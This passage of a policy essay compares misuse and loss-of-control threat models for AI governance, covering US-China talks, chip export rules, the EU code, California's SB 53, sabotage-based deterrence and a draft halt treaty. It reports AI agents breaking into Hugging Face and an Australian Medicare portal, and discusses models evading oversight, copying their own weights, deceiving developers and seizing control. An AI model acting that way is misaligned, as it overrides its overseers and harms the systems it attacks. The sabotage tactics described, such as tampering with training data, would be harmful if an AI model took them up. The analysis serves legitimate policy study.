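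Bernardi and colleagues provide a more systematic way to find such measures. They divide the path to a disaster into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy is about the first two steps. They use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

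Governments could make it harder or riskier for a terrorist group to attack a power grid with AI, for instance by improving detection of intrusions and agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance. If the group attacks anyway, the grid operators' security software and warnings from other operators might keep it out, which is defence. If the group gets in and cuts the power, spare capacity and a rapid repair plan would limit the harm, which is remedy. These measures work equally well whether the group stole its model, downloaded a published one or trained its own from scratch.

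Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, but Kapoor and Narayanan, in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want it to be the main defence. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. They also fear that governments would respond to each failure with stricter controls, from licences for new models to limits on where AI researchers may travel.

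Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is from computer security. For many years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used the same tools and had the advantage of full access to their own systems, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, and want them to get the kind of AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have. For biology, they suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find and close the gaps.

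*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly predicts that AI security will resemble fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation. It would focus security efforts on the cloud services and customer accounts through which people use AI. That is sensible for closed models but would do little about open-weight ones.

By the formula from the misuse argument, if 10,000 potential attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success in a year, these defences would have to cut that chance a hundredfold, to 0.001%, to bring the yearly risk of a successful attack down to about 10%. That may be possible for a single weakness in updated software, but it would be much harder for a hospital network or a DNA screening system. Measures that limit the damage matter more when some attacks are bound to succeed. Good masks and quick detection could turn a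 possible pandemic into a small outbreak, and a city with spare transformers can recover from a successful attack on its power grid.

Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that resilience is also politically difficult. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the US government is good at any of this. It is much easier for a president to restrict a few AI companies than to improve security at thousands of hospitals. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. Someone less optimistic could conclude that the defences won't be ready in time and that restrictions are the only measure governments are likely to adopt.

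### What a delay is worth

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Toner, describe restricting dangerous models as a way to gain time for defences, although Toner reads them as wanting to stop their spread indefinitely. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time restriction can gain and how much freedom is worth giving up for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, but even that may be worth having. Suppose hospitals need a year to secure their networks against a new kind of attack, and open-weight models can carry it out after six months. The hospitals would be exposed for the remaining six months, and a restriction that delayed the spread by that long would prevent the exposure.

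The same delay helps much less if the defence takes longer to build. If a new type of vaccine needs five years, a six-month buffer leaves people exposed for 54 months, and another six months reduces this only to 48. Some biological defences are that slow. Companies produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, but scientists have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without getting one to the public. Biology therefore gives governments the best reason to want a long restriction, but long restrictions on a fixed capability are the hardest to maintain. A short delay could still save many lives if governments used it to stockpile masks, which is quicker than inventing a vaccine.

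Defenders also have an advantage if they can use better models than the attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could offer tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

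A better model is also little help to defenders if the attacker's model is already good enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Extra ability helps defenders least in fields where performance has nearly reached its ceiling. Pilz and colleagues accept that defences may be inadequate in biotechnology, and want governments to prepare ways of restricting abilities that heavily favour attackers. Toner agrees that better models can help defenders in some cases, but she doesn't think this justifies making nonproliferation the main strategy.

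Her own strategy could fail too. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she worries that a new technique might suddenly make existing open-weight models much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the models would already be on people's computers.

### Spread and loss of control

Toner explicitly limits her argument to misuse. She is less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Restrictions at the frontier also need to cover fewer developers.

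But a dangerous capability that first appears in frontier models later spreads to cheaper ones. Suppose the first model able to escape its developer's control costs $100 million to train. At the rates in the table, a model that costs $100,000 to train could have the same ability about one and a half to five years later, and inspectors who watched only the largest projects would miss it.

A long halt to frontier development has the same weakness. Governments would have to police a fixed capability limit, possibly for decades, while more developers became able to reach it each year. The cost of reaching it would probably fall more slowly during a halt, because followers would have no newer models to copy and companies would have less reason to invest in better training methods. How much more slowly is unknown, since every estimate of the rate comes from a period when developers were advancing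 rapidly.

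## What governments and companies have restricted and agreed

No government has ordered a halt to frontier AI development. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have mainly agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents. Their talks are still useful evidence about the two threat models, because American officials have offered China several reasons to cooperate on AI, some of which have worked better than others.

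### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, when their presidents met near San Francisco. The following year they sent delegations to Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls, though a Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently.

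Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. They also cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. New evidence of the danger might change the second attitude but would do little to change the first. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power.

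In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says the administration didn't seem very interested.

In early 2026, the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published papers on whether the US and Chinese governments could cooperate against AI misuse by non-state actors. Officials took up a similar idea in May, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Around the time of that month's Beijing summit, Lawder reported for Reuters that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. US officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt financial markets.

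The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he doubted there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

The agenda had widened by September. Before that month's summit in Washington, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi Jinping called for AI development to always remain under human control. The White House then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super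 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

An incident channel between governments could help with both misuse and loss of control, but a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that an agent had broken into the country's Medicare portal, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have sped up that report.

### What has happened since October

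In a speech before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives much the same account. Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

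Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

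| Date | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control | The two governments agreed to it |
| May 2026 | A protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models | US officials announced a plan |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Agreed, according to the White House, but with important details missing |
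| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent described an understanding that no written statement includes |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them without details |

Nothing in the table requires either government to keep a particular person or company from using an AI model, or to stop one of its own companies from building a more capable model.

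In Shenzhen, Xi again said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding that Bessent described is about who decides to launch a military operation, so Xi's call may be less of a change since Geneva than it sounds. Both armed forces could follow that understanding while a company lost control of a model in its own data centre. It could still help with passive loss of control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

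The planned exchange on testing is more relevant to active loss of control, because developers can test a model for deception or unauthorised attacks before release. The exchange might also be awkward to carry out, because a good test of hacking skill can reveal which weaknesses its designers know about, and neither government will want to show those to the other.

### Why misuse is easier to discuss

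A government that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists protects its own people even if its rival does nothing. But a government that stops its companies from building more capable models may fall behind if its rival doesn't do the same. Governments therefore need much less trust to cooperate against misuse than to limit frontier development.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers saw AI as a winner-takes-all race, and that almost none supported formal talks with China on governing it. His colleague Scott Kennedy said China sees several races and is concentrating on using AI in manufacturing, robots and other parts of its economy. If Kennedy is right, a limit on frontier models would hurt the United States more than China. The Los Angeles Times suggests that China could also win concessions by claiming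 to be behind. It compares this to China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. American officials therefore have reasons to think a limit would favour China, and Chinese officials tend to suspect a trap, but neither government wants terrorists to have a better cyberweapon.

However, misuse is an easy basis for agreement only if the measures are mild. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so an agreement not to publish dangerous weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would interfere with how those companies do business. American companies that already keep their best weights private would have to change much less, so Chinese officials might well see the agreement as another trap.

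The 2024 agreement between the United States and China on nuclear command shows that the two governments can also limit themselves. It was probably an easy promise, since neither had much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. Limits on AI capabilities would probably be harder to agree on, because both governments want more capable AI very badly.

### The charge that misuse is a "fig leaf"

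Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because an AI takeover sounds less respectable. She calls misuse their "fig leaf" and thinks it harms their cause. Onlookers hear an argument for keeping AI from terrorists indefinitely, which would be very invasive and probably wouldn't work. When she presses these advocates, she often finds that they want something more modest, such as delaying the open release of new capabilities by a year or two and stopping China from stealing American models. They expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions wouldn't have to last long. Her own view isn't so different, and she thinks the gap between what they say and what they mean causes bitter and unnecessary disputes.

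She exempts Hendrycks and colleagues, who do argue for long-term restrictions because of misuse. One of them, Alexandr Wang, is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA reports that he published an essay on 22 November saying it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he helped write, had openly warned about loss of control but recommended different measures against it, so the essay doesn't prove he was hiding this concern earlier.

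Advocates can reply that their motives don't matter if the measures are worth having for either reason. Securing model weights, for example, guards against both terrorists and careless new competitors. Testing a model before release can show both whether it can help people make pathogens and whether it tends to attack computers without permission. A legislator can support these measures without deciding which danger is greater.

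This is a good reply for measures that both threat models support, but not where they differ, such as on whether trusted companies also need restricting and for how long. If advocates conceal their main concern, a government could adopt their policy and still leave out the protection they most wanted.

Governments may also have become more willing to hear the argument about loss of control, which has been less respectable than the one about misuse. In 2024, American officials raised runaway AI with China in Geneva and made no progress. In 2026, the presidents of both countries talk publicly about keeping AI under control, even if they don't mean quite what Barnett and Scher mean by it.

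### Controls on chips

American export controls are the strongest existing restrictions on AI. Their main target is China, a rival great power, though they are often described as nonproliferation.

The US Commerce Department introduced the current series of chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added controls on the machines that make such chips and on the fast memory the chips use. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) links these rules to the military uses of advanced chips. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, says they were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. Delaying advanced AI is a frontier target in Toner's sense.

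The newest rule closes a gap in the earlier ones, which let a Chinese company that couldn't import the best American chips rent their computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, since nothing was shipped to the customer. On 16 November 2026, it released a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from a restricted country access to a large amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in such a country. A data centre that already has the chips may need permission before renting them out in this way.

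The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Regulators calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H200 chip has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

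A buyer who stays below the threshold gets far too few chips to train a frontier model. But a group that had obtained a model's weights and needed eight H200s to run it would use only about 1% of the threshold, so the rule was plainly not written to catch terrorists. A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, but the Commerce Department can also demand a licence when it thinks a particular sale is too risky.

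The restricted countries include some small pariah states, such as Iran and North Korea, but the rule is aimed primarily at companies in China, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Suppliers will have to keep records of how data centres check their customers, and those records might also help investigators find a criminal who has rented chips under a false name.

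American policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and has now formally cancelled it. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip. By November, Trump was saying that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would be content if it got none. He also acknowledged that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell.

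Members of his government disagreed about this. KJZZ reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. The Commerce Department issued the November rule but said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that wording as a sign of the split. It also notes that the department had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

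The timing had more to do with smuggling and rivalry than with any terrorist plot. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced chips to China.

The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet China's own account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI and, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), did not mention chip controls. The two governments have therefore discussed AI safety during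 a chip dispute, which is an improvement on Geneva, though they haven't yet had to agree to any difficult concessions.

The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks support this interpretation. He says American companies need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks.

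The chip controls may reduce the risk of loss of control by leaving fewer developers able to reach the frontier, and so fewer who could have a fatal failure. But they don't limit the American developers already there, and officials defend the controls as a way for those developers to win.

### Accusations of copying

Chip controls are less useful if a Chinese company can copy an American model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models at a fraction of the original cost. It didn't accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic later reported an illicit attempt to distil one of its most capable models in its account of misuse up to August 2026.

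The accusation combines a commercial complaint with a safety argument. An American company loses money if a rival sells a cheap imitation of its model, even if nobody uses the imitation to cause harm. The White House also claimed in its memo that the copiers deliberately remove safety measures, which, if true, could also help criminals and terrorists. Officials could address the safety problem by testing copied models for dangerous abilities, including models that American companies copy from one another. A policy aimed only at Chinese copiers would mainly protect the American lead.

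### Companies' own restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to some of their models without waiting for an international agreement. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but limited access to its full cyber abilities.

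The companies chose whom to trust, while governments mostly tested and advised. Bessent said in May that the US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed their weaknesses. The Treasury planned to help smaller regional and community banks afterwards.

Early access is one way to use Toner's adaptation buffer. Starting with the largest banks makes sense if their failure would do the most damage. But small banks have fewer security staff, and a hospital in a poor country may not be offered access at all. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview before these organisations are ready, early access will have mainly protected the organisations already best able to protect themselves.

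Limited release does less to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI can still run a restricted model in their own data centres, give it tools and use it in their research. Keeping the model from the public prevents some accidents by careless customers, but fewer outsiders can then notice strange behaviour. Limiting public access could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

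### Rules that cover both dangers

The most detailed existing rules cover both misuse and loss of control. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to assess four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the EU's AI Act binds these developers whether or not they sign. The code gives them one way to show that they comply with the Act.

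Several of its commitments apply before release. A developer must evaluate a model at suitable points during its development, protect the weights, and continue developing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer's security measures should also guard against the model trying to copy its own weights out of the company. This is quite different from a nonproliferation agreement that treats the developer as a safe holder of the technology. However, the developer makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable, which is a weakness because a company in a race has a reason to judge its own risks leniently.

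California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident could result from expert-level help with a weapon, from a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading its developer's control.

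SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company will manage the risk of such a model getting around oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it wouldn't qualify as a loss of control. A separate provision can cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

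China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers both dangers too, but it is only guidance. Its first edition, published in September 2024, four months after the Geneva talks, warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. Chinese experts were evidently taking the idea seriously at about the time Chinese diplomats were calling it theoretical. This makes Sullivan's explanation that the diplomats suspected a trap more plausible.

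| Instrument | Legal force | Duties inside the developer before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Evaluate the model during development, secure its weights, and continue only if the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Follow a published framework that covers internal use, and send the state summaries of the risks |
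| China's framework 3.0 | Guidance | No binding duties |

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get government permission before training a more capable model. Both could still learn about a dangerous model before the public does, if its developer recognises the danger and reports it honestly. Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so an international version of these duties would have to overcome his objections as well as China's suspicions.

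## How each threat model shapes a governance regime

The existing rules mostly require developers to assess and report dangers. A regime meant to prevent a catastrophe would also have to forbid some things, and which ones would depend on whether its designers worried more about misuse or loss of control.

| Question | If misuse is the main danger | If loss of control is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
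| Whom does it restrict? | Terrorists, small pariah states and anyone who might supply them | The leading developers, and anyone who could catch up with them |
| What does it restrict? | Access to set abilities, such as expert help with pathogens | The training of more capable models, and automated AI research |
| Who checks, and how? | Companies check customers, and officials check shipments of chips | Rival governments inspect each other's data centres |
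| When can it end? | When defences catch up | When developers can show that going further is safe |

Under a misuse regime, a government can leave much of the checking to AI companies, because they don't want terrorists as customers and lose little by turning them away.

A loss-of-control regime would have to restrain the companies that gain most from continuing development, and their governments usually want them to win. A country that acted alone would also gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

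The burden of proof also differs, because a misuse regime lets developers go ahead until somebody identifies a dangerous ability, while a loss-of-control regime would stop them until somebody showed that the next step was safe. A water company can hire hackers to test whether its defences have caught up with the threat, but nobody can test a superintelligence before building one. This makes it much harder to say when a restriction based on loss of control should end.

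### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different remedy for each danger. Their three levers would keep AI from rogue actors, including anyone who might release an unsafeguarded agent. To address gradual dependence on automation, they suggest better forecasts of where automated decisions will lead and legal duties that keep AI agents loyal to their users. They rely on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to counter a race to superintelligence, including automated AI research that escapes control.

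The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if the other can still destroy it. Suppose the United States tried to build a superintelligence before China did. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of it, and they might be able to dominate China if they kept control. The Chinese government would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the Americans, knowing this, would have a strong reason not to start. China would have the same reason not to start a project of its own.

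To sabotage an AI project, a government could first spy on it, then secretly tamper with its training data or weights so that the finished model performed badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this tampering to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If tampering failed, the government could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and then bomb the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

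They think the great powers are already in this position because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it. They say they are describing the situation, not calling for attacks. But they want governments to prepare more ways of hacking rival projects, make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them.

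The standoff isn't supposed to last for decades. A government that wants to use AI without being attacked has a reason to let its rivals inspect its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if relations improved enough, several countries could supervise a slow, very cautious attempt to build a superintelligence and agree on how to share the benefits.

The most serious problem with MAIM is timing. As Barnett and Scher point out, a rival has to notice a dangerous project and disrupt it before the project produces a decisive advantage. Suppose it takes three months to notice and one month to act. If a decisive lead requires three years of ordinary progress, the rival has plenty of time. But if automated research makes progress ten times as fast, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the lead will take only 3.6 months, and sabotage after four months will come too late.

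The threat also has to be very credible if the prize is very large. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the value that a government places on success, and L its loss if the sabotage works. The attempt looks worthwhile if

(1 − s) × G > s × L

or, rearranged, if s < G ÷ (G + L). If officials value success at nine times the possible loss, they will go ahead unless they think sabotage is at least 90% likely to work. A rival could raise the possible loss by threatening more than the project itself. If the loss were as large as the prize, a 50% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter them. However, that would mean threatening a wider war.

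Secret sabotage may not deter anyone. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may never realise that a rival was responsible, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage. But a government that thinks it has a software bug will fix the bug and try again. It might also mistake a real bug for an attack and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, which would help with attacks that the attacker admits to.

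Deterrence works on governments but may not work on an AI system that has already escaped control. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that such a system would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to threaten. Rivals would therefore have to stop a project before anyone lost control of it.

Generous and colleagues, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also think it "seems impossible at the moment" for governments to deny AI to rogue actors, because safeguards are brittle, open models are close behind the best closed ones, and the United States can't control what other countries release. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for gaining time to build defences, but Generous and colleagues note that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never materialise.

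### An Off Switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher would prefer that governments halt dangerous AI development by agreement rather than by sabotaging one another. They use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping that development worldwide. Building an Off Switch wouldn't commit anyone to using it. A government that saw no need for a halt today might still want to be able to call one after a serious accident.

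The draft agreement by Scher, Barnett and colleagues shows what a halt might involve. The United States and China would form an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they could. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but either country could overrule it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
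| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site before it starts |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is quite low. California's strictest duties begin at 10²⁶, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using models like DeepSeek-R1, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training.

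Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips that a developer has. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre open to inspection. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the upper limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

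or about two years. They would reach 10²² in about a week. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore secretly train a small model but would find a banned run impractically slow.

Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters in their territory and put them in declared sites. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to see what the chips were doing, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100.

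Chip limits would soon fail if training methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary home computers. The draft therefore also bans research on better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips.

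To enforce the research ban, governments would interview AI researchers, put auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes enforcement more manageable than it sounds. But they accept that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a completely different kind of AI would be much harder to find.

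Members couldn't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. If the council ordered an inspection of a member suspected of cheating, that member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A violator could face sanctions or have to give up its chips. If these penalties didn't work, other countries could disrupt the violator's project themselves, much as they would under MAIM.

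The weakest part of the draft is that the council has to act by consensus. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated, the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to rule out in 1946. Both countries would still have satellites and spies, so a blocked inspection would probably arouse suspicion. But the suspicious country would have to either do nothing or act on its own.

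The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious project that the whole world could monitor.

Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and that each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. The draft's inspections and penalties are a good answer to the worry about secret projects, but it has no comparable answer to governments that want the technology. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures. They believe leaders would act if they understood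 that the risk of extinction might be 10%, but a leader could understand the arguments and still think the risk much lower.

The draft would also give governments a great deal of power over researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its developers might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is convincing if such a system is likely to arrive soon, but if it is many decades away, the surveillance would be a heavy burden to impose so early.

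Some AI companies hope to automate safety research. If that succeeds, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think this could work but call it "an irresponsible gamble". The first AI systems able to do the research might not be trustworthy, and people would have to rely on them before knowing how to check whether they are.

The draft, which appeared in November 2025, may already be out of date. It concentrates on training because it assumes that running existing models does little to speed up AI research. Amodei's statement that AI is increasingly able to build its successors makes that assumption doubtful. Scher and colleagues warned that if governments waited too long, inspectors would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive and might not be possible.

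### Ratings of four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare the halt and the sabotage standoff with two other scenarios. In the first, which they call a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence. In the second, a light-touch world, companies develop AI with little interference, much as they did when the paper came out in May 2025. They use "lock-in" to mean that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

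| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, and they depend on how well each plan works. A halt might carry little risk of war if every major power agreed to it, but forcing a nuclear-armed country to stop would be very dangerous. Someone who shared Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about loss of control would lower the two "high" ratings in that column, which would remove much of the reason for preferring a halt to a light touch.

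Barnett and Scher rate three of their four scenarios low for misuse risk, but their ratings of the same three for loss of control range from low to high. If they are even roughly right, a government could do very well at keeping AI from terrorists and still be heading for a catastrophic loss of control.

### Three cases

Suppose a terrorist group smuggles eight H100s into a rented building and uses them to run an open-weight model. A misuse regime is meant to prevent cases like this. Officials might notice the sale, or the chips might detect that they were in the wrong country and shut down. If neither happened, the group could continue, because the model is already public and no AI company is involved.

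The halt agreement would do less to stop this group. The smuggling would break its rules on selling chips, but eight H100s are half the number that would require a declared site, and running an existing model would still be legal. The group would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues say the chip limit might have to come down to eight H100s, which this group still wouldn't exceed. Eight newer chips, each more than twice as powerful, would exceed the present limit, but inspectors would struggle to find them.

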